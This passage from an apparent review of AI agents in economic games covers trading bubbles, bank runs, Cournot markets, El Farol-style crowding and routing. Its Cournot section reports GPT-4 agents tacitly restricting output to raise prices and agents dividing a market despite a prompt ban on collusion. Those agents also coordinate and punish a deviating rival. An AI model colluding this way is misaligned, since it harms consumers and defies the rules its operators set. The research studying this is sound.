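A model's behaviour among its own copies was therefore a poor predictor of its behaviour among different models. Gemini-3-Flash was the most stable of the 15 models in the first test but a source of volatility in the second. Saxena and colleagues tried only one combination of six different models, so they can't say how common such unpredictable markets are.

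### Trading instead of forecasting

Agents trading an asset have also produced very different results depending on the model. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) studied a market in which shares pay an average dividend of 0.7 per period, cash earns 5% interest, and each share is worth 14 at the end, so the fundamental value is 14 throughout. Twenty copies of the same model traded for 30 periods, and 19 groups of people played the same game.

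People produced large bubbles, and their average price was typically about 21 away from the fundamental value of 14. The six models stayed much closer to it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were typically less than 1 away, and GPT-3.5 was the furthest, at about 5. Gemini 1.5 Pro's prices were well below 14 before they recovered. When all six models traded together, prices stayed near 14 in two markets and formed a modest bubble in the third.

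These results suggested that language models would make markets more stable, but a later study with more models found a much wider range of outcomes. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) ran a 20-period version of the market with 14 models. DeepSeek V3 kept the price almost exactly at 14, while the price with GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.1 was typically more than 10 away from that. With Llama 3.3, a newer model of the same size as Llama 3.1, the price was only 0.2 away.

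The two studies also report very different errors for the same models. GPT-4o's typical error was 0.9 in the first and 5.3 in the second, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 0.7 and 4.3. The markets had the same dividends, interest rate and fundamental value, but differed in length and prompt wording. If such details can change a model's error more than fivefold, we should have little confidence in a ranking of models from a single study.

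In these markets, whether purchases are strategic complements or substitutes depends partly on the traders' plans, so an analyst can't determine it from the market's rules alone. A trader who plans to hold shares until the end should sell when others push the price above 14, which makes purchases strategic substitutes. A trader who plans to resell next period should buy if others are about to buy, which makes purchases strategic complements. Ouyang and Sui found that agents' reasoning shifted towards resale during bubbles. Some agents recognised that the price was too high but bought anyway, hoping to resell.

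Ouyang and Sui found that prompting every agent to chase momentum made bubbles larger, while prompting every agent to focus on fundamentals made bubbles smaller. But Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation and Miscalibration in LLM Stock Return Forecasts*, found that language models overestimated how strongly trends in real stock returns would continue, and that prompts did little to correct this. One possible reason for the difference is that a prompt can direct agents towards the experimental asset's known value of 14, whereas real shares have no known value.

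In a more recent experiment, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The language models received a signal of the asset's fair value and traded towards it. When some agents buy, the price rises and the others have less reason to buy, so their orders are strategic substitutes.

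Prices followed the fair value more closely as language models replaced random traders, even when the agents also read mixed market commentary. But when all the commentary claimed that the signal was 25% to 30% too high, pricing errors in markets with only language models rose to between five and seven times their baseline. In that condition, only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price towards the fair value.

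The agents in this market shared a mistake despite negative feedback. In the forecasting experiments, people with negative feedback quickly discovered their mistakes from the price. Here the agents were wrong about the asset's value, which they couldn't learn from the price alone.

Mixing models may not solve the problem, because different models may make the same mistakes, and shared mistakes don't average out as more agents join. Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and compared how their decisions deviated from what the gap between price and value would predict. The deviations were more alike in pairs of more capable models, whether or not both models came from the same company.

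### The missing negative-feedback test

*Machine Spirits* has no negative-feedback markets, so it can't show how much the sign of the feedback matters for its 15 models. Outcomes varied under positive feedback, so the sign alone doesn't determine the price path. But this variation doesn't establish that design matters more than the sign, because all the bubbles might disappear if the feedback were reversed.

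The payoffs give some reason to expect fewer bubbles under negative feedback. The bubbles in these experiments depended on feedback that rewards agents for sharing an error, and negative feedback removes that reward.

But agents that kept following trends would make the price swing wildly, because much less trend-following is enough to destabilize the price under negative feedback than under positive feedback. Stability would therefore depend on whether the agents noticed their losses and changed their method.

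The evidence is mixed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave trends almost no weight under negative feedback, and Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini abandoned a method that had stopped working. On the other hand, Chen and colleagues found in simulations that models extrapolated more strongly when the trends in a series were less persistent. Prices that jump back and forth across equilibrium have no persistent trend. But the forecasts in that study didn't affect the returns, so the models weren't responding to the effects of their own extrapolation.

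Other recent work doesn't fill the gap. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) notes that replications of laboratory experiments with language models have concentrated on bubbles and asset markets. It studied double auctions, where buyers and sellers both post offers, and found that language models converged on the competitive price less well than people do. We therefore can't assume that language models will be stable in a market that people find easy.

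Qwen3-14B would be a good model for the missing test under negative feedback, because turning its reasoning on or off already determines whether it produces bubbles under positive feedback. If it settled under negative feedback with reasoning on or off, the agent's design would matter only under positive feedback. If reasoning made it swing under negative feedback too, the sign of the feedback would determine only what kind of instability the agents produce.

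## What decides the outcome when several equilibria are possible?

Each forecasting market had one equilibrium, so we could use theory to identify the equilibrium price. With stronger complements, a market can have two or more equilibria, and knowing that the agents' actions are complements isn't enough to predict which one they will reach. That depends on the size of the payoffs and on what the agents believe about one another, and agents with different designs can form different beliefs.

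### Two outcomes for one fund

Suppose ten investors hold shares in a fund. Anyone who leaves now gets 1. Anyone who stays gets v, minus 0.1 for each investor who leaves, because the fund has to sell assets cheaply to pay them. If v is 1.3, staying pays 1.30 when nobody else leaves and 0.40 when all nine others do. Everyone staying is therefore an equilibrium, and so is everyone leaving. An investor does better by staying if fewer than three others leave, and by leaving if more than three do.

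Near that tipping point, a couple more departures change everyone's best response from staying to leaving, so the loop gain is far above one. When the loop gain is always below one, as in the two-firm pricing market, the agents can't have two such outcomes.

Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained bank runs this way in 1983. In their theory, any event that everyone notices and expects others to react to can start a run, even if it has no bearing on the bank. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), Rajan and Ruaño object that a theory with two possible outcomes can explain a run afterwards but gives a bank supervisor little to measure beforehand.

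### Risk dominance

An investor with no idea what the others will do might treat every number of departures from zero to nine as equally likely. The average number of departures is then 4.5, so staying is worth v − 0.45 on average, and staying beats leaving only if v is above 1.45. An equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the best choice for an investor with these beliefs. When v is 1.3, leaving is risk-dominant, although everyone would earn 30% more if they all stayed.

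Risk dominance also matters for agents that learn. According to *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017), the risk-dominant equilibrium in a symmetric game with two players and two actions has the larger basin of attraction, meaning that more starting points lead to it.

The theory of global games gives the same cutoff by a different argument. Suppose each investor has only a private estimate of v, within 0.05 of the truth. Anyone whose estimate is below 1 leaves, because staying pays less than 1 on average even if nobody else leaves. An investor with an estimate of 1.05 would stay if the other nine did. But on average about one of the nine has an estimate below 1 and leaves, which cuts the expected value of staying to 0.94, so this investor leaves too. That gives investors with slightly higher estimates a reason to leave, and so on upwards.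 A similar chain of reasons to stay runs downwards from very high estimates, where staying is best whatever the others do.

The two chains meet at 1.45. An investor exactly at the cutoff can't tell whether the others' estimates are higher or lower, so every number of departures from zero to nine is equally likely, just as for the investor with no idea. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme published the general result for two players with two actions in 1993. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, they showed that only the risk-dominant solution remains when the private errors are small.

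Theory can therefore predict an outcome even when several equilibria are possible, but the prediction depends on the exact payoffs and on what investors know.

### Thirty AI investors

*Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a European Central Bank working paper, tested whether AI investors behave as these theories predict. The simulated fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom can redeem their shares. Each investor who redeems receives 1, which the fund raises by selling assets worth 1.25. Those who stay share the remaining assets, whose value is multiplied by 2θ, where θ measures the strength of the fund's investments.

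| θ | Staying pays, if nobody redeems | Staying pays, if the other 29 redeem | Equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.59 | Everyone redeems |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.79 | Either |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.05 | Everyone stays |

Both outcomes are possible when θ is between 0.50 and about 0.76, which the paper rounds up to 0.77.

The Q-learning investors trained for 500,000 rounds in 25 separate runs. The LLM investors were copies of DeepSeek's R1-0528, a reasoning model from 2025. Each read a description of the game and made a single decision.

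Outside the middle range, both kinds of investor did what theory predicts. Within it, the Q-learners consistently switched together from redeeming to staying at a θ of about 0.56. Anand and colleagues calculate that the switch should come at 0.558 if each investor expects the others to decide by tossing a coin. The global-games cutoff for the same fund is 0.572. The observed switch was close to both predictions, but the experiment can't locate it precisely because the tested values of θ were about 0.025 apart.

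In the middle range, some LLM investors redeemed and others stayed. Anand and colleagues used another language model to extract each investor's beliefs from its written reasoning. When θ was 0.55, investors who expected the others to coordinate on the best outcome stayed. Those who expected the others to play safe all redeemed, as did those who gave both actions equal odds or considered only the worst case.

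The investors disagreed even though they correctly worked out how many redemptions would make staying a mistake. They also had identical prompts and a temperature of zero, but tiny numerical differences between runs of the model were enough to make its reasoning diverge. The prompt's wording mattered too, since fewer investors redeemed when it described the same payoffs without mentioning a fund.

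A split like this isn't an equilibrium. If θ is 0.60 and ten of the others redeem, staying pays 1.13, so those who redeemed would have done better by staying. Investors who could see the result and choose again might soon all make the same choice. The LLM investors' first choices were hard to predict, but the experiment can't show whether they would have settled on one choice if they had played again.

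### The hot stove

Anand and colleagues then made the fund's return risky. The remaining assets doubled with probability θ and otherwise became worthless, whereas before they were multiplied by 2θ for certain. The average return was the same, so investors who care only about averages should behave as before, and the LLM investors did. The Q-learners kept redeeming at values of θ up to about 0.85, although staying is the better choice above 0.76 even if everyone else leaves.

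The paper attributes this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and then avoids cold ones too. After each new result, these Q-learners move their estimate of the payoff from staying a tenth of the way towards that result. If θ is 0.80 and everyone stays, the estimate hovers around 1.60. Each default cuts it by 10%, so five in a row take it below 1, the certain payoff from redeeming. The chance of such a run is only about 1 in 3,000, but the investors face each level of θ thousands of times during training.

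Once the estimate is below 1, the investor redeems and sees the results that could correct it only through random experiments, which happen in fewer than 1% of rounds by the end of training. Each investor who gives up on staying also lowers the payoff for the rest, so strategic complements spread the mistake.

Learning speed affected how long investors kept choosing to stay. At a θ of 0.80, investors first learned to stay, whatever their learning rate. Fast learners later went back gradually to redeeming until they all redeemed, while the slowest learners were still staying when the simulation ended.

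The switching point also depended on the details of the gamble. When a default paid 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the Q-learners switched to staying at a θ about 0.20 lower. In a version where all the investors could redeem and the fund could run out of money, they didn't switch until θ reached about 0.95. Actions were complements in every version, so the sign couldn't have predicted these shifts.

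### Private signals

Private information had the opposite effect on the two designs. When each LLM investor received its own noisy signal of θ, all 30 reasoned that the others would redeem if their signals fell below some cutoff. Their redemptions followed the global-games prediction closely, though not perfectly, across the range of θ. In one round with θ at 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed because their signals differed, while the theory predicts an average of about 22 redemptions.

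The Q-learners followed the theory when signals were precise, but redeemed too often when signals were noisy. Investors with bad signals redeemed, so those with good signals learned that staying invested earned less.

The LLM result may be fragile, because the prompt set out the signals as a textbook would, and some of the LLM investors explicitly recognised a global game. Real investors aren't told how everyone else's information was generated.

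### Newer models in a bank run

*Ex Machina* tested only one language model. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) compared seven newer ones in three situations: 15 depositors could withdraw from a bank, eight lenders could demand repayment from a borrower, and 15 backers could fund a project that needed 14 of them. Each group consisted of copies of one model. The agents could succeed in each situation if they coordinated, but the researchers chose the numbers so that failure was also likely.

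| Model | Bank survived | Debts paid | Project launched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

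No model coordinated reliably. DeepSeek's depositors saved the bank every time, but DeepSeek's lenders always brought down the borrower. Five runs are too few to rank the models precisely, since a model that succeeded 40% of the time would still fail all five about 8% of the time.

The set-up probably exaggerated the danger of bank runs. Each round, depositors gave a probability of withdrawing, and the simulator drew the result. A depositor who gives 10% every round has a 72% chance of withdrawing within the 12 rounds. If all 15 depositors did this, then by about the eighth round withdrawals would on average exceed what the bank could survive, even if no one panicked.

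Changing the rules helped as much as choosing a better model. With the same models, the share of banks that survived rose from 23% to 74% when depositors could join a coalition whose members couldn't withdraw without giving notice. But the effect depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 went from no successes to five, while GPT-5.6 Terra still failed every time.

A single setting inside an agent, such as how cautious it is, can also affect which equilibrium the agents reach. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) studied pairs of learning agents in a stag hunt, where hunting a stag pays well only if both hunters do it and hunting a hare is safe. The least cautious pairs learned to hunt stags and earned a combined payoff of about 60, while the most cautious pairs learned to hunt hares and earned about 20.

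### Does design matter only when theory leaves the outcome open?

Anand and colleagues conclude that AI architecture is a major determinant of financial stability. Their two kinds of investor faced the same payoffs and the same strategic complements but produced different outcomes, which challenges the hypothesis that the environment matters more than the agents.

One reply is that design mattered only when the environment allowed several equilibria. In the baseline game, theory correctly predicted the behavior of both kinds of investor whenever there was only one equilibrium. On this view, a regulator could rely on the environment after checking that it allowed only one equilibrium.

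The default-risk result doesn't fit this reply. When θ was between about 0.76 and 0.85, everyone staying was the only equilibrium. The LLM investors stayed, but the Q-learners redeemed. A defender of the hypothesis could exclude these Q-learners because they didn't respond to their incentives and aren't adaptive in Milgrom and Roberts's sense. But the same algorithm with the same settings responded well when returns were certain. So even a regulator who knew each environment would have to test the algorithm in it to find out whether the theory applied.

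Language models can also differ more when theory predicts one outcome than when it allows several. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Their scores were fairly similar in coordination games, which typically have several equilibria, ranging from 0.62 to 0.85. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so theory predicts that self-interested players who know when the game ends will never cooperate. Yet the models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

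Fairness as well as points may influence models that cooperate, in which case the points don't fully describe their payoffs. But a model's values are part of its design, and an analyst who looked only at the rules of the game would miss them.

### When the past shouldn't matter

*When Machines Meet Each Other* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides another test, using a game in which agents gain from one another's participation. Fifty GPT-5 agents predicted how many of them would join an activity at a given price. Each agent valued the activity differently, from 0 to 49, and gained an extra 0.25 or 0.75 for every other participant. These numbers are also the loop gains. Both are below 1, so each price has one equilibrium, apart from small differences that arise because the number of participants must be whole.

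Without history, the agents expected too few participants at low prices and too many at high prices. Their typical error was 6.7 participants with the weaker complements and 14.0 with the stronger ones. An agent that assumed half the group would join, then counted how many would want to join on that assumption, would err in the same directions, by 4.3 and 12.8 participants. The agents may therefore have stopped reasoning after about one step, although Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

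The agents' predictions depended heavily on past prices, which should make no difference because the payoffs depend only on the current price and how many others join. With the stronger complements and the longest memory, the typical error was about 5 when prices moved steadily in one direction, but 13.9 when the same six prices were reordered to swing back and forth by smaller and smaller amounts.

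The length of the agents' memory also mattered. When prices fell steadily, agents with the shortest memory were typically wrong by 17.2, compared with 5.0 for those with the longest, even though the payoffs and equilibria were identical.

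## Do AI agents overshoot when their actions are substitutes?

Some AI agents overshoot when their actions are substitutes, but not always where the theory predicts. Language models over-corrected in a game where their guesses had to add up to a target. In markets where they chose how much to produce, they more often held output down or divided the market between them. When agents competed for a limited resource, some of the crowding came from agents that kept trying to use it regardless of what the others did, so they were failing to respond rather than overreacting.

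### Four firms that should have overshot

In Theocharis's model, four or more firms that respond fully to last round's output should overshoot by more each round. *Stability of the Cournot Process* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2002) tested this with 48 students playing firms in groups of four. The price was 100 minus total output, each unit cost 1 to make, and each firm's equilibrium output was 19.8. An on-screen calculator could show the most profitable response to any output by the other firms, and the students used it in about two rounds out of three.

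In half the groups, every student could change output in each of the 40 rounds. The loop gain was −1.5, so exact best responses would have made output cycle between 0 and 49.5 units per firm. In the other groups, a random draw made each student repeat their last output a third of the time. This cut the average adjustment speed to at most 0.67, below the stability limit of 0.8, so these groups should have settled.

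Both kinds of group stayed close to equilibrium. Over the last 20 rounds, total output averaged 84.0 in the groups predicted to be unstable and 82.6 in the others, compared with an equilibrium of 79.2. Output also varied less in the second half of the experiment than in the first.

The theory assumes that players move exactly to their best response. The students were stable because they did this only about 5% of the time. In the groups that were free to adjust, students closed less than 80% of the gap to their best response in about half of all cases and moved the wrong way in another fifth.

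Huck and colleagues found that the students' choices fitted a mixture of roughly 57% best response and 43% copying the average output of the other three firms. Copying has a loop gain of +1, so the mixture has a loop gain of about −0.4 and settles quickly. The outputs were substitutes, but copying made the students act partly as if the outputs were complements, which cancelled most of the overreaction.

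However, Huck and colleagues mention a five-firm experiment in which total output converged but individual firms' outputs did not, possibly because the firms had different costs.

### Guesses that must add up

The most direct measurement of overshooting by language models comes from a game in which players' guesses must add up to a hidden number. After each round, the players learn only whether the total was too high or too low and, in some games, by how much. Suppose three players' guesses add up to 30 too many. If each expects the others to repeat their guesses, each lowers their guess by 30, and the total becomes 60 too low. The guesses are strategic substitutes, with a loop gain of −2 for three players and −16 for 17.

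*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared groups of 2 to 17 language models with groups of people of the same sizes. When the players knew the size of the error, human groups corrected 77% of it on average, while the language models corrected 139%. In 19 of 21 comparisons, the models reacted more strongly than people.

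A group that corrected 139% of its error every round would still settle, because the error would change sign each time but shrink by 61%. But averages hide large differences between models. Without step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3.3 used all 15 permitted rounds in every game with more than three players when given the size of the error. With step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 took 8.4 rounds in groups of four to seven, about the same as people, who took 8.7.

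In groups of ten or more, 19% of human players kept the same guess throughout a game, but none of the language models ever did. Keeping the same guess stabilises the group because fewer players correct the same error, just as electricity users who ignore the price stabilise a grid.

Training made a version of Qwen2.5 change its guess less often. Maini and colleagues rewarded it for keeping its guess when it gave a coherent reason. All the models in this study are now old, so the results show that language models can overshoot, but not how much current ones do.

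### Language models as producers

In quantity-setting markets, the prompt can determine whether language models play the equilibrium at all. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, gave Gemini Pro agents different instructions in a Cournot market and in a game of bidding for a shared resource:

| Instruction | Behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Maximise profit in this round only | Settled at the Nash equilibrium |
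| Maximise total profit over a stated number of rounds | Changed actions slowly, with results that depended on the starting point |
| No information about the number of rounds | Unstable, and very different from model to model |
| Several rounds, with the gains from cooperation pointed out | Moved towards the highest joint profit |

In one two-firm market, the equilibrium output was 5 per firm, but total profit was highest when each produced 3.75. Both agents started at 5. One cut its output to 4 and then to 3.75, and the other had followed it to 3.75 by the fifth round. Near the end of the game they raised output again, since they had no future cooperation left to lose.

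Yao and colleagues then made one firm raise its output from 3.75 to 5.625. The other agent punished it by raising its own output from 3.75 to 5. In a one-round game, the same change would lower that agent's best response from 5.63 to 4.69. The agent thus moved in the same direction as its rival, as it would under strategic complements, although outputs are strategic substitutes in the one-round game. Classifying the one-round game therefore did not correctly predict the direction of the agent's response.

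When there were more than two agents, they cooperated if they could see each firm's output but played somewhat erratically if they saw only the total. Their reasoning suggested that they cared about fairness, and an agent that cares about fairness needs to know how much each firm produced. A purely self-interested agent would not need the individual figures, because its profit depends only on its own output and the total.

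In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), GPT-4 agents held back output when they played each other, without being given any hint about cooperation. The agents chose output and investment for up to 300 rounds. Against software that always played a best response, GPT-4 converged to the Nash equilibrium in all three runs. Against another GPT-4 agent, it cut output to as little as half the equilibrium level, and average prices ranged from 10% to more than 80% above equilibrium. With five firms of different sizes, prices were 12% to 32% above equilibrium. The four largest firms held back output, while the smallest, with 5% of the market, produced more than its equilibrium amount.

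Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the agents held back deliberately, because they chose nearly optimal investments. Those investments show that the agents weren't simply incompetent, but two cautious agents could also have drifted to lower output together after noticing that profits rose. When best-response software replaced the agents controlling the two largest of the five firms, prices fell almost to the equilibrium level.

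*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI agents divide a market, which is different from restricting its output. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash were used to run two firms that each made two goods. The study scored each run by how far the firms specialised and how concentrated the market for each good became, compared with equilibrium. Half of the 90 runs without any rules fell into the most severe category. Pairing different models made little difference.

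Banning collusion in the prompt also made little difference, with 44% of runs still in the severe category. When software imposed fines and suspensions after detecting signs of collusion, this fell to 6%. The fines changed the agents' payoffs, so changing the environment worked much better here than changing the prompt.

High scores in this study don't necessarily mean high prices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues based their market on an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which each firm had one good that cost it 40 per unit and another that cost it 50. The firms often specialised more than they would in equilibrium, making about 80 units of their cheaper good and 5 of the other instead of about 47 and 27. The price of each good is 100 minus half its total output, so these outputs give a price of 57.50, below the equilibrium price of 63.33. Each firm also earns slightly less than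 in equilibrium.

These results don't show that language models resist overshooting. With two firms and linear demand, the market reaches equilibrium even if both firms play exact best responses. Deshpande and Jacobson calculated that best responses would also have returned their five-firm market to equilibrium within six rounds. Because their demand curve had constant elasticity, outputs in that market may not have been substitutes at every level. A better test would put four or more current models in the linear market that Huck and colleagues used. The over-correction in the guessing game is a reason to expect that market to be less stable with models than with students.

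### The El Farol bar

When agents compete for a fixed number of places and all make the same prediction about whether there will be room, they all turn out to be wrong. The economist Brian Arthur illustrated this with El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Suppose 100 people each decide whether to go, and the evening is enjoyable only if no more than 60 turn up. If everyone predicts a quiet evening, everyone goes and the bar is packed, but if everyone predicts a crowd, nobody goes. Going to the bar is a strategic substitute because each person has less reason to go when more of the others do.

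Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned this into the minority game, in which an odd number of agents repeatedly choose between two sides and those on the less popular side win. The main finding, as described in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), is that even simple agents can keep attendance close to capacity if their strategies differ enough, while agents with similar strategies swing together between overcrowding and unused capacity. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how correlated the agents' choices are.

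### Seven small models and a coin

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, tested seven agents that competed for one to six places. An agent that tried for a place won if there was room for everyone who tried, and an agent that held back won if there wasn't. The agents used language models, such as GPT-2, that are small enough to run on a cheap device.

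Johnson compared five levels of sophistication. At the simplest level, each agent tried for a place at random, with a probability equal to the number of places divided by seven. The other levels used identical models that learned from their results, different models that didn't learn, different models that did, and different models that learned and formed groups.

When the resource had places for fewer than about half the agents, the coins overloaded it least often and the identical learning models overloaded it most often. When it had places for more than half, the different models that learned did best and almost never overloaded it. Johnson found the same crossover with 11 and 15 agents, and concluded that the ratio of places to agents determines whether sophistication helps or hurts.

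The coins are easy to analyse. With two places, each of the seven agents tries with probability 2/7:

| Agents that try | Share of rounds |
| --- | --- |
| None | 9.5% |
| One | 26.6% |
| Two | 31.9% |
| Three or more (overload) | 32.1% |

This is a modest standard, since coin flips fill both places without overload in less than a third of rounds, while a simple rota would do so every time.

The coins also have an unfair advantage, because the experimenter sets their probability using the number of places and agents, and the language models aren't given either number. Each model is given the recent attendance figures and forecasts how likely each possible figure is next. Code outside the agent then adds up the probabilities of every figure within capacity. If the total is 30%, an agent that fully follows its model tries with 30% probability, and one that does the opposite tries with 70% probability.

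At the two most sophisticated levels, the agents started evenly spread between following their model and opposing it. If all seven models made the same forecast, these tendencies would cancel, and an average of 3.5 agents would try regardless of the capacity. Johnson reports that with groups, average attendance stayed around three or four even when there was room for more.

This alone could produce a crossover. Suppose seven agents ignore all information and toss fair coins, so that 3.5 of them try on average:

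| Places | Overload with coins adjusted to capacity | Overload with fair coins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

Fair coins do worse than the adjusted coins with up to three places and better with four or more, as the sophisticated agents did. With one place, the agents that formed groups overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time, close to the 94% for fair coins. So the crossover may have little to do with intelligence, because agents whose average demand doesn't depend on capacity will overload a small resource and underuse a large one.

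Fair coin flips don't explain all of the results, though. With two places, forming groups reduced overload by about 12 percentage points. Johnson attributes this to the agents usually splitting into two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over, which prevented all seven from moving together. With many places, the groups made overload slightly worse.

Correlation can also make overloads more severe without making them more frequent. If a single random draw decided whether all seven agents tried, with a 2/7 chance that they did, they would overload the two places in 29% of rounds, slightly less often than if each agent drew separately. But all seven would try in each of those rounds, and both places would be empty in the other 71%.

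Johnson suggests that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should run identical cheap software. The calculation supports this only if each car's software has the numbers of cars and stations as inputs and makes its random choices independently of the other cars.

### Crowding without overshooting

Mori and Johnson removed the coins' advantage by telling larger language models both the capacity and the number of agents. With four agents and two places, GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, while independent coins would do so in 31%. Smaller models from the same companies overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds, but the difference between large and small models can't be attributed to size alone because the runs also differed in other ways, such as the mix of personalities in the prompts.

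Those personalities had a large effect. With three agents and one place, the overload rate depended on how the prompt described them:

| Personality of all three agents | Overload |
| --- | --- |
| Cautious | 25% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
| Trend-following | 81% |
| Optimistic | 89% |

The optimists tried for the place in about nine rounds out of ten, so attendance was fairly steady and nearly always too high. They weren't overshooting the way cobweb farmers do. Across all the experiments, three agents tried in every round and never got a place. A group like this can be stable by the definition used for prices even though its members are doing badly and not responding to their losses.

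We therefore can't tell from an overload rate whether agents are cycling. A group that alternates between nobody and everybody using the resource overloads it in half the rounds, while a group that always exceeds capacity by one agent overloads it in every round. To distinguish them, we need to know how attendance changes from round to round.

In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 language-model agents around a simulated bar that was pleasant only when at most 60% of them were there. The agents developed a preference for going to the bar that wasn't in their instructions, which was another reason for crowding, and they didn't fully solve the problem.

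### When agents can watch each other

Seeing what others did can help agents that need to match but hurt agents that need to differ. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) tested ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in six games of 20 rounds each, varying how many of the others' past moves each agent could see. More information improved results or left them unchanged in the two coordination games, but made them worse in a version of the El Farol game with seven places.

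Agents tended to avoid what they had seen others do in the El Farol game and to copy it in the other five games. This supports part of the hypothesis, because identical agents reacted differently depending on the game. But avoiding the crowd doesn't help if every agent does it at once, because agents that all see a full bar will all stay away the next time.

Whether actions are complements or substitutes doesn't explain all the results, however. More information also lowered payoffs in a game where agents could contribute to a common pool. Each agent in that game earned most by contributing nothing, whatever the others did, so contributions were neither complements nor substitutes. Ilami and Heydari instead attribute the pattern to whether the behaviour that spreads is good for the group. They measured payoffs rather than stability, and El Farol was their only game of substitutes in which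 agents had to spread out.

Even within that game, the setup determined how attendance changed over time. Ilami and Heydari chose the bar's capacity and described the bar as the desirable default so that attendance would swing back and forth. With less careful choices, the agents all tended to stay at home. Decisions to go to the bar were substitutes in both cases, so we could not have predicted from that alone whether the agents would cycle or get stuck.

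### Two roads

Traffic is the clearest example of agents that learn sensibly and still overshoot. In *The route to chaos in routing games*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) analysed a large population of drivers who choose between two roads, where the travel time on each road is proportional to its traffic. Every driver uses multiplicative weights, a standard learning rule that shifts probability from the slower road to the faster one, and shifts more when the difference in travel time is larger.

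If x is the share of drivers on the first road and b is the equilibrium share, the next share is x/(x + (1 − x)e^(a(x − b))). The number a is proportional to total traffic and rises with the learning rate, so doubling the traffic has the same effect as making every driver react twice as strongly. The equilibrium is stable only if a is at most 2/(b(1 − b)), which is 8 when the roads are identical.

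Suppose the roads are identical and 60% of drivers start on the first one. If a is 4, the share on the first road falls to 50.1% the next day and stays close to half. With five times as much traffic, a is 20 and the share goes to 17%, then 99%, then 1%, then 99%. Almost everyone switches roads every day to avoid the previous day's jam, which causes a jam on the other road.

If one road is better than the other, the share can follow even more complicated paths. When 70% of drivers would use the first road in equilibrium, the limit for a is about 9.5. As a rises above that, the share first alternates between two values, then cycles through four, and eventually becomes chaotic. Two nearly identical paths can then separate, come close together and separate again, without ever repeating.

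Chotibut and colleagues proved that each road's long-run average share of traffic is exactly its equilibrium share, even when the shares vary chaotically from day to day, so an engineer who checked only monthly averages would see the expected traffic on both roads. But with identical roads and very heavy traffic, drivers' average travel time approaches twice its equilibrium level.

Lowering the learning rate over time doesn't always stop the swings either. For any fixed learning rate, however small, some level of traffic makes the roads unstable. If traffic keeps growing while the learning rate falls, the swings can continue forever.

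Road use is a strategic substitute at every level of traffic, so the sign doesn't show whether the limit has been crossed. The same is true of the bar and the charging stations, where capacity, speed and how closely the agents move together can all change while the sign stays negative. Speed may be the easiest of these to control. If a is 20 but each driver moves only a fifth of the way to the probability the learning rule gives, the share on the first road goes from 60% to 51% to 50%, and stays there.

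## Do pricing algorithms settle, and at what price?

Most pricing algorithms settle, but many settle above the competitive price, which is the Nash equilibrium price of a single round. In the earlier two-firm market, the competitive price is 4, while the firms' combined profit is highest when both charge 6. Simple learners usually end up near the competitive price, while programs that remember past prices often end up well above it. Language models can end up near it or well above it.

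### Learners that see only their own profits

Prices of differentiated goods are usually strategic complements, and under linear or logit demand there is only one equilibrium, so by Milgrom and Roberts's theorem, adaptive sellers converge to it. But a seller on a large online marketplace may not know the demand curve or its rivals' costs. It sees only the profit from the price it charged, which computer scientists call bandit feedback. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, prove that a broad class of learning rules can get close to the equilibrium using only this feedback.

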